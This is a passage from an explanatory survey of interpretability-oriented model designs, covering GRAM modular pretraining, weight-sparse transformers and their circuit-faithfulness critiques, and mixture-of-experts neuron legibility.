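The negative values arise because the filtered models used the freed computation on other topics. Another measure of the penalty is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much computation a legible model needs as a dense one to reach the same loss. For topics unrelated to biology, the new method's multiplier is about 1.05, though the paper elsewhere gives the penalty as 6%. The original version of gradient routing finished with roughly the loss that the model trained without biology articles had reached after 20% of its training, so it needed about five times as much computation as that model.

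Strict separation also made the reserved weights worse at their own subject, and the model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before they were deleted. Looser separation reduced that penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. A designer therefore has to balance how capable a module is against how easily it can be removed.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, eased this conflict by giving each subject extra neurons of its own. Their method, called GRAM, keeps the ordinary block of neurons as a shared core and adds a small module for each subject:

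output = E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

E₀ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core.

The team trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At 800 million weights, the models performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary model trained with the same compute, and running a module added at most 10% to the active weights in the neuron blocks. Switching on several modules together didn't make them worse. The larger the model, the further it fell behind on a subject when that subject's module was switched off, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion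 weights.

A separate test on children's stories measured what the core can do without a module. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model did 61% of the way through its training. A model never trained on those stories matched the ordinary model at 65%, so most of the remaining ability probably came from general language skills.

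GRAM gives a network readable components, but their contents remain hard to interpret because the method doesn't constrain how a module represents what it learns. Roland and colleagues also caution that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one if the two overlap heavily.

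## How do weight-sparse transformers work, and what do they cost?

Weight-sparse transformers are legible at a finer scale than models built with gradient routing or GRAM, which leave the weights inside each part dense. Training sets nearly all of a weight-sparse transformer's weights to zero, so each neuron keeps only a few connections and a person can trace a behaviour from one neuron to the next. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025. Some of the circuits they found are small enough to draw in full, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

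### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, with small changes. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers call channels. The researchers trained them on Python code that larger OpenAI models had generated. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. The researchers hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits appear even in small models.

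In each training step, the optimiser first adjusts the weights as usual to reduce the loss. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Keeping two weights out of five, for example, would turn 0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.02 into 0.9, −0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if a single update makes it large enough to be among those kept.

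At the start of training, all the weights can be nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights then tightens steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The researchers found that this gradual reduction helped considerably, though some much faster schedules reached a similar loss. By the end of training, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The limit also covers the numbers that represent each token at the input and the constants that neurons add to their sums, so the researchers can widen a model without adding nonzero weights.

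Activations are sparse too, but only mildly. Wherever a block reads from the residual stream, writes to it or passes numbers between its own parts, the model keeps the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. The model also has one dense component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all. It adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the token just before it. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other.

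### Finding a circuit

Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read one by one, so the researchers looked for the few that matter for a particular behaviour. They wrote 20 tasks in which a piece of Python can continue in one of two ways, such as these:

| Task | Possible continuations | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | `')` or `")` | Which quotation mark opened it |
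| Close a list | `]` or `]]` | Whether the list is inside another list |
| Use a variable | `.add` or `+=` | Whether the variable holds a set or a string |
| Continue a loop | `in` or `:` | Whether it is a `for` or a `while` loop |
| Open a file | `r` (read) or `w` (write) | The name of the file |

They then treated the model as a graph. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

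To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node a switch, which is a number between −1 and 1. A node with a positive switch works normally. A node with a negative switch always outputs its average activation over the training data. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt in the task and every position in the text. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce

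task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how much each node counts. An on-off switch gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the researchers substituted the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. They then changed the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a target loss. This was normally 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. The search is sensitive to its settings, and the team ran it 256 times for every combination of model and task.

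Mean ablation fixes a node at its average value. This removes what the node conveys about the current prompt but keeps its usual level, which later nodes may rely on. The circuit has to perform the task with everything else ablated. The researchers also tested the reverse, and the model did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. Neither test establishes how the full model does the task, and a replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found pruned circuits that worked differently from the models they came from.

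### Closing a string

The clearest example is a circuit that closes Python strings. A string can open with a single or double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The circuit starts at the opening quotation mark, in the model's first block of neurons. One neuron is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects quotation marks. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

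An attention head then copies the quote type to the end of the string. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key, and the larger the product, the more of that token's value it copies. In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the neuron that records the type, so the head copies mainly from the opening mark. A positive result raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative result raises the score of the single one.

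The query hardly depends on the text. When the researchers fixed it at a constant value across all the training data, the loss rose by only 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the channel for queries and keys, and the channel for values. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Because there are so few edges, the researchers were optimistic that someone could understand this circuit from its connections alone, without a task to guide the search. One of its nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked that node as a good example, and not every node was as consistent.

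### Counting brackets

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Every opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a residual channel as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head activates only if this average exceeds a threshold, and then raises the score of the double bracket.

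An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly closes it with a single bracket. Conversely, a two-token comment containing an opening bracket, placed before the flat list, would raise that list's average to about 0.17, and the circuit would wrongly close it with two.

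The researchers predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the model made them. The full model and the pruned circuit both failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The full model's predicted mistakes are stronger evidence for the circuit than its score on its own task, because nobody had selected the circuit for getting long lists wrong. The dense models' failures suggest that they count brackets in a similar way, although a different method could also fail on long lists.

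This circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. The simplified account covers six channels with 283 edges, but leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. The researchers also traced part of a circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the variable appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day of work, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

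### Smaller circuits, higher loss

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training distribution. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss.

The researchers improved this trade-off by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. If the number of neurons doubles, each has half as many connections on average, so there is less to read at each one. There are also more possible places for the connections. Specifying which L of N possible weights are nonzero takes roughly L log N bits, so doubling N adds about one bit per nonzero weight.

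Circuit size is only a proxy for legibility. The researchers also tested whether they could restrict each node in a circuit to two values, such as on and off, without harming performance on the task. This often worked, but some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. One node in the bracket task has separate levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. For a given model size, the restriction generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger. Longer training lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs, though much less than in dense models.

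### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains a weight's role in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to pick out those places. One program might detect a number between 200 and 299, and another a letter right after a quotation mark.

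To test a program, they switched the weight off everywhere except at the positions the program picked out as mattering. For a good program, this restores at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, while keeping the weight on only at the other positions restores at most 25%. The program must also pick out no more than half of all positions and keep working on text that wasn't used to write or choose it.

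About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Those two models had different training data. In a better comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. Most nonzero weights have no short explanation of this kind, and a program that passes describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

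### Why the models are so expensive

The compute multiplier of 100 to 1,000 applies to both training and running a sparse model. Skipping the zeros would reduce the compute, but if the hardware treats a sparse matrix like a dense one, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero in a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000.

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have most of their arithmetic capacity in tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Tensor cores are fast because they work on whole blocks of numbers. The chip copies a block of neighbouring entries into a small, fast memory and uses them in several multiplications before it fetches more. If one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, only about 33 of the 32,768 entries in a block of 128 by 256 weights would be useful,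 and they could be anywhere in the block.

The GPU's other units can handle nonzero weights one at a time. Based on raw speed alone, they would be faster than the tensor cores once fewer than about 6% of weights were nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found they were faster only below 1%. Tensor cores can also skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with at least two in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles their speed.

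Special hardware probably wouldn't close the gap either. If a nonzero weight can connect any input to any output, the chip has to route each weight separately. The wiring for this takes up space that a chip for dense matrices can use for arithmetic units.

Training is even harder to speed up. For each weight matrix, a training step includes three large multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error signal back to earlier layers, and the third computes the update for every weight. Only the first two use the sparse weights. The third multiplies activations by error signals, and the current method computes the result in full because a zeroed weight might become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster. The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, zero or not, and training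 went worse when the researchers discarded most of these averages.

Part of this drawback may be avoidable. The researchers report that many neurons die during training, meaning they stop contributing anything, and hope that better ways of restarting them would help.

Sparse training can even save compute when legibility isn't the goal. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a study of training with limited data, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. That result is for the most compute-efficient level of sparsity, whereas Gao and colleagues chose their level to get small circuits.

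Gao and colleagues also found it hard to scale weight-sparse transformers beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them legible, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. A sparse model with that many nonzero weights would need matrices with 124 billion entries if one weight in 1,000 were nonzero.

### Bridges to a dense model

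Because dense models need much less compute, the researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before each attention block and each block of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back.

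Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also includes mixed runs, in which one model processes the text up to a certain block and the other continues from there. The sparse model learns to take over from the dense model and match the predictions the dense model would have made, and to produce activations that the dense model can continue from. With eight blocks, there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each block, but the researchers used only runs that switch once.

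They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model by changing a node in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model. In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. They took the node that recorded the type of quotation mark, measured how its activation would differ for a single quote, and added the translated difference to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

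The other test used code ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. The researchers changed a node that marks lines beginning with words such as `if` or `while`, because those lines should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

In both cases, a change that made sense in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one. The dense model must therefore represent something similar, but it may compute or use it differently. Two tests on hand-picked nodes aren't enough to tell how often the bridges would work, and the researchers call these results preliminary. Sparse and dense models also tend to do poorly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models with different random starting weights, which is indirect evidence that they have more in common.

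### Ways around the cost

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in larger dense models. If the compute multiplier stayed the same at that size, the largest sparse model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of GPT-3's ability. They also propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, which would take less compute than explaining everything the dense model does. Another suggestion is to combine weight sparsity with a mixture of experts.

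Larger circuits may be hard to read even if someone can afford to train the models. Commenting on Gao and colleagues' forum post announcing the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers also expect complex behaviours to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

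OpenAI's summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), suggests overcoming the inefficiency by either extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train legible ones. Others have since tried both.

The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* came with code that trains sparse models about three times as fast as OpenAI's, which offsets only a small part of the hundredfold increase in compute. On two of its three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

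Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, applied weight-sparse training to models with about 416 million weights and the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's. The models predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Sheng and Fu trained them further with reinforcement learning after ordinary training. Ablating certain nodes in a sparse model made it worse at proofs that combine several rules but largely preserved its accuracy on proofs with a single rule. The method therefore still works after reinforcement learning, at least on a narrow, artificial task. But Sheng and Fu set only 25% to 90% of the weights to zero, so even their sparsest model kept about 100 times the share of weights that OpenAI's sparsest models kept.

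Starting from a trained dense model saves much more. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. A researcher can switch off each unit separately. The method chooses A and B so that the layer's outputs on sample text change as little as possible.

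Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest GPT-2 with sparse ones. The errors added up across layers, giving a loss of 3.90 nats, which fell to 3.44 after they retrained only the nonzero values. A sparse model that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The replacement took 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the model trained from scratch took 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, the circuits from the converted GPT-2 remained effective, but ablating those from the model trained from scratch hardly affected it, so the search had missed something.

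The converted model had about 32% as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, far more than one in 1,000. The researchers also replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights, and again found circuits with fewer connections than rival methods did. They don't show that the method would work for a whole model of that size, or with nearly all the weights removed.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense and instead limited how many neurons could be active in each layer. They estimated that lowering the limit from 64 to 8 would require only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss in a small model trained on children's stories.

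In ordinary attention, each token draws at least slightly on every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every link between tokens a gate that can close it completely, then retrained existing models to open as few gates as possible without exceeding a fixed loss. In OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, 0.44% of the links remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 nats. The circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons. This makes it much easier to see which tokens and components exchange information, but what each component does with that information still depends on dense weights.

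## Do the small circuits show what a weight-sparse model really computes?

A small circuit shows that a few of a model's nodes are enough to do a task, but the full model may do the task differently. In February 2026, Jacob Drori of the Anthropic Fellows Program tested for this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained new weight-sparse models, extracted circuits with a close copy of OpenAI's pruning method, and found that small, readable circuits could differ in important ways from the models they came from.

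### The replication

Drori trained three sparse models and one dense model on simple English stories. Each had two layers, and the sparse ones kept between one weight in 64 and one in 500. The circuits had to complete three kinds of sentence:

| Task | Example | What decides the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | The gender of the name |
| Two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | The gender of the first name |
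| Questions | "why do you want that key?" | Whether the sentence is a question |

The sparse models' advantage in circuit size, mentioned in the previous section, was clear on the first two tasks and weaker on the third.

OpenAI's researchers had switched nodes off by fixing them at their average activation, but Drori set them to zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect it to be a node's neutral state. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits. With averages, the circuits for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes instead of about 10.

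### Circuits that don't match the model

Drori invented a nonsense task to test whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. After an opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 nodes were enough to reach a loss below 0.05 nats, or a probability of about 95% for the required word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

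The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. Pruning can find such a small circuit even for a nonsense task because there are so many combinations of nodes. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30, and some of them may produce a behaviour that the whole model never shows.

Another circuit, pruned for the pronoun task, left out a step the model relies on. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name and copies its gender. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the head gave every token equal attention. It still worked because the values it copied were large on names and close to zero on other words. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model averages over the whole sentence, and would miss how it finds the name.

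Some nodes also changed roles when the model was pruned. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node had positive activations on male names before pruning and negative activations on female names afterward.

The last test used sentences with two names. Drori pruned the model only on sentences in which the names had different genders, so two rules would give the right answer:

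- use the pronoun that matches the first name;
- use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both names are male, the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences and 89% on the others, so it must mostly follow the first rule.

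Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so they followed the second rule. Pruning on both kinds of sentence would have ruled out these circuits, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour may not know which extra cases to include.

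### How normalisation lets a pruned model cheat

Layer normalisation makes it easier for a small circuit to succeed. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the model turns the stream into predictions. If pruning has removed most of the stream's usual contents, this step enlarges whatever remains.

Suppose 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 5. The rest of the stream is perpendicular to this and has length 12, so the whole stream has length √(5² + 12²) = 13. Rescaling the stream to length 1 shrinks the 5 to 5/13, or about 0.38. Now suppose a circuit keeps only three of the 50 nodes, which add 0.3, and the perpendicular part of its stream has length 0.4. The whole stream then has length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so rescaling raises the 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the three nodes seem to contribute more than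 all 50 did.

Drori found that the stream shrank after pruning. To keep this from inflating the remaining nodes' contributions, Drori recorded the scaling factors in the full model and reused them in the pruned model. In the example, the three nodes would then contribute only 0.3/13, or about 0.02. With fixed factors, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These circuits also did better on sentences with two names of the same gender in a larger model, but worse in a smaller one. Fixing the factors therefore doesn't solve the whole problem, although Drori tuned the pruning only once for each case, so the difference between the models may be partly luck.

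After pruning, OpenAI's method also adjusts the scale and offset of the model's final scores, because pruned models are often overconfident or underconfident. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

### How well the original checks hold up

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits could do the task alone and that the model did much worse without them. Deleting a circuit shows that its nodes matter, but it doesn't show that the other nodes are unimportant or that the circuit's nodes do the same job in the full model as they do alone.

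The researchers also said that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. First, if two values of a node are equivalent under the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, replacing its activation with any value it takes on other text must not harm performance. The circuits met the first requirement on some tasks but not others, and in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

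They defended mean ablation by arguing that freezing nodes can put a model into a state it never normally reaches, which should hurt performance much more often than help it. Mean ablation would then tend to make circuits look larger than they are. That is plausible for randomly chosen nodes, but pruning searches for the rare sets of nodes that improve performance when frozen, and the nonsense task shows that it can find them. Still, Drori used zero ablation and much shallower models, so OpenAI's circuits may have fewer of these faults.

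The best evidence for an OpenAI circuit is still that the bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. The researchers studied three circuits by hand but reported this test only for this one.

Researchers had earlier raised doubts about circuits in ordinary models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that seemingly unimportant details of the ablation method strongly affected how faithful a circuit appeared. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, and found that two of the three failed to match it on those inputs.

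More recent work on activation-sparse models uses similar checks. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that could predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with 95% of the full model's probability. Deleting those neurons left 20% of that probability. The researchers caution that such scores are only proxies, because nobody knows the true circuit.

Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. But OpenAI used the same algorithm to get its main evidence for sparse training, which is that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's. Drori therefore suggests finding a better test of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm so that its circuits pass, and repeating the comparison.

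*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that deleting 70% or 90% of the weights in image models did not reduce the number of nodes in their circuits at the same fidelity. The circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the dense model, but only because the models had fewer weights left. These models were made sparse after ordinary training and kept at least 100 times the share of weights that OpenAI's sparsest models did, so the result may not apply to models trained to be sparse.

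### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

A commenter on Drori's post suggested that pruning finds misleading circuits because the ablated nodes can cancel each other out. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the score of the right answer. Outside it, node A adds 4 and node B subtracts 4. Switching both off leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter. Switching off only A lowers the score to −3.

The commenter proposed testing a circuit by ablating random subsets of the other nodes, or by letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset. If the circuit contains everything that matters, it should work no matter which other nodes are ablated. The adversary needs some limits, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by combining small amounts of noise. For example, it could be required to choose a single set of ablations for a whole batch of text.

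Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a dense language model with 67 million weights. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one pattern of activations and writes another. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and a typical token needed about 205 of them. They trained the decomposition to keep the model's predictions roughly the same when random or adversarial combinations of the unneeded pieces were switched off.

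They then looked for the pieces that close an angle bracket. After `< u , v`, the full model gave `>` a probability of 55%. When they simply switched off everything outside the circuit, 14 pieces were enough to predict the bracket. With adversarial ablation, the 14-piece circuit failed completely, and a working circuit needed 158 pieces.

The simpler test also missed an essential step. Switching off a few pieces that carry information between tokens in one attention layer lowered the full model's probability for `>` from 55% to 1.5%. When the researchers removed the same pieces from the larger circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed close to 100%. They wrote in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits.

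Their own decomposition also fails against a strong enough adversary. After 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, its predictions differed from the full model's by a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats (zero means identical predictions). After 160 steps, they differed by about 25 nats. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, so testers have to decide how strong an adversary a faithful circuit should withstand. Their model was also dense, so the experiment can't show how much OpenAI's sparse circuits would grow under the same test.

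### Explaining weights without a circuit

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided having to choose a circuit by testing single weights in the full model. A language model wrote a short program to predict where in a text each weight matters, as described in the previous section. They sampled weights from four models: one of OpenAI's sparse models, one of Drori's sparse models, the dense counterpart of Drori's model, and Pythia-70m.

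| Model | Passed one test on new text | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gave ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the single test. The stricter test lowered every rate but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but 47% in Pythia, where the rest depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

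Looking at single weights can reveal more than looking at a neuron as a whole. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seemed to detect verbs of speech. Some of its incoming weights raised its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", but others lowered it on "thought" and "believed", and several responded to punctuation. Of its 86 incoming weights, 66 had effects too small to analyse.

These results, which don't depend on OpenAI's pruning method, support the claim that sparse training makes a network's parts more readable. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still lack a reliable explanation. Some may have several unrelated functions, while others may have a simple one that the programs couldn't express. Most programs checked for particular words or characters, and they couldn't test, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person.

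The results depend heavily on the kind of program. One weight in OpenAI's model helps prevent it from closing a string too early. For this weight, a program that used only the current token failed completely, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A program that could also use up to eight earlier tokens passed easily. Changing the language model changed the share of weights that passed by up to 30 percentage points, although the share was always higher for the sparse models.

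Even for a weight that passes, the program describes only the cases in which that weight matters. Testing weights one at a time can also miss backups, because removing one of two weights that do the same job may change very little. To explain a whole behaviour, a researcher still has to work out how the weights act together, which is what the pruned circuits were supposed to show.

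## Are mixture-of-experts models legible without extra cost?

Weight-sparse transformers take a lot of compute, while mixture-of-experts models (MoEs) save compute and have become the standard design for large language models. The evidence only partly supports the idea that MoEs are also easier to read, which would make models legible without extra compute. An MoE's neurons may be easier to interpret than a dense model's, and a small change to training can make groups of experts usable on their own, but each expert is still a dense network.

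### How routing works

In an MoE, the experts take the place of the block of neurons in each transformer layer. To choose among them, the router multiplies the token's residual stream x by a learned matrix R, which gives one score per expert:

s = R x

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into weights g and adds up the weighted outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

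If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5 for a token and k is 2, only the first two run on that token, with weights of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27. Some models also have shared experts that run on every token.

Left alone, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts, so training usually adds a load-balancing penalty:

n Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With one active expert per token, the penalty is 1 if all experts get equal use and n if one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability.

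Routing lets a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model have many more weights than it uses on any one token. For each token, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compared an MoE with a dense model that used the same number of weights per token (1 billion) and was trained on the same data. The MoE averaged 60.1% on nine multiple-choice tests, and the dense model averaged 54.1%. Routing reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because all 14 billion of the MoE's weights must be in memory.

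An active expert is not designed to be sparse internally. Each expert in Qwen3 has 768 neurons, and each neuron takes input from the whole residual stream through dense weights. Gao and colleagues propose making the experts weight-sparse, which would address this.

There is still a reason to expect cleaner neurons. Yang and colleagues point out that an MoE layer is mathematically the same as one very wide layer with most of its neurons switched off. In Qwen3, that layer would have 98,304 neurons, of which at most 6,144 are active at once. With more neurons to spread across, features can overlap less.

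### Less overlap in toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this idea by adding experts to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In one experiment, networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while the MoEs divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other, and the researchers found less superposition in networks with more experts.

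The dense network used its greater overlap to reconstruct the features more accurately. Its loss was 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of the mixture-of-experts networks, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. All the networks had the same total number of weights, so the dense one used more of them on each input.

Routing is also easier in the toy model than in a real one, because the toy router receives the features before they overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features interfere less, so a single neuron could still respond to several features.

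### Cleaner neurons in real models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in six MoEs and six dense language models. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 20 features of computer code, 12 features of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics) and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept.

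The test measures how few neurons it takes to detect a concept. For every neuron j in an expert or a dense layer, the researchers calculated

aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

They then trained a simple classifier on the k neurons with the largest values, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, the concept has its own neuron, and if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across them. They scored each classifier by its F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the concept's examples that it finds.

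Classifiers that used a single neuron were often nearly perfect for the MoEs but did much worse for the dense models. This gap appeared in all four groups of concepts and shrank as k grew.

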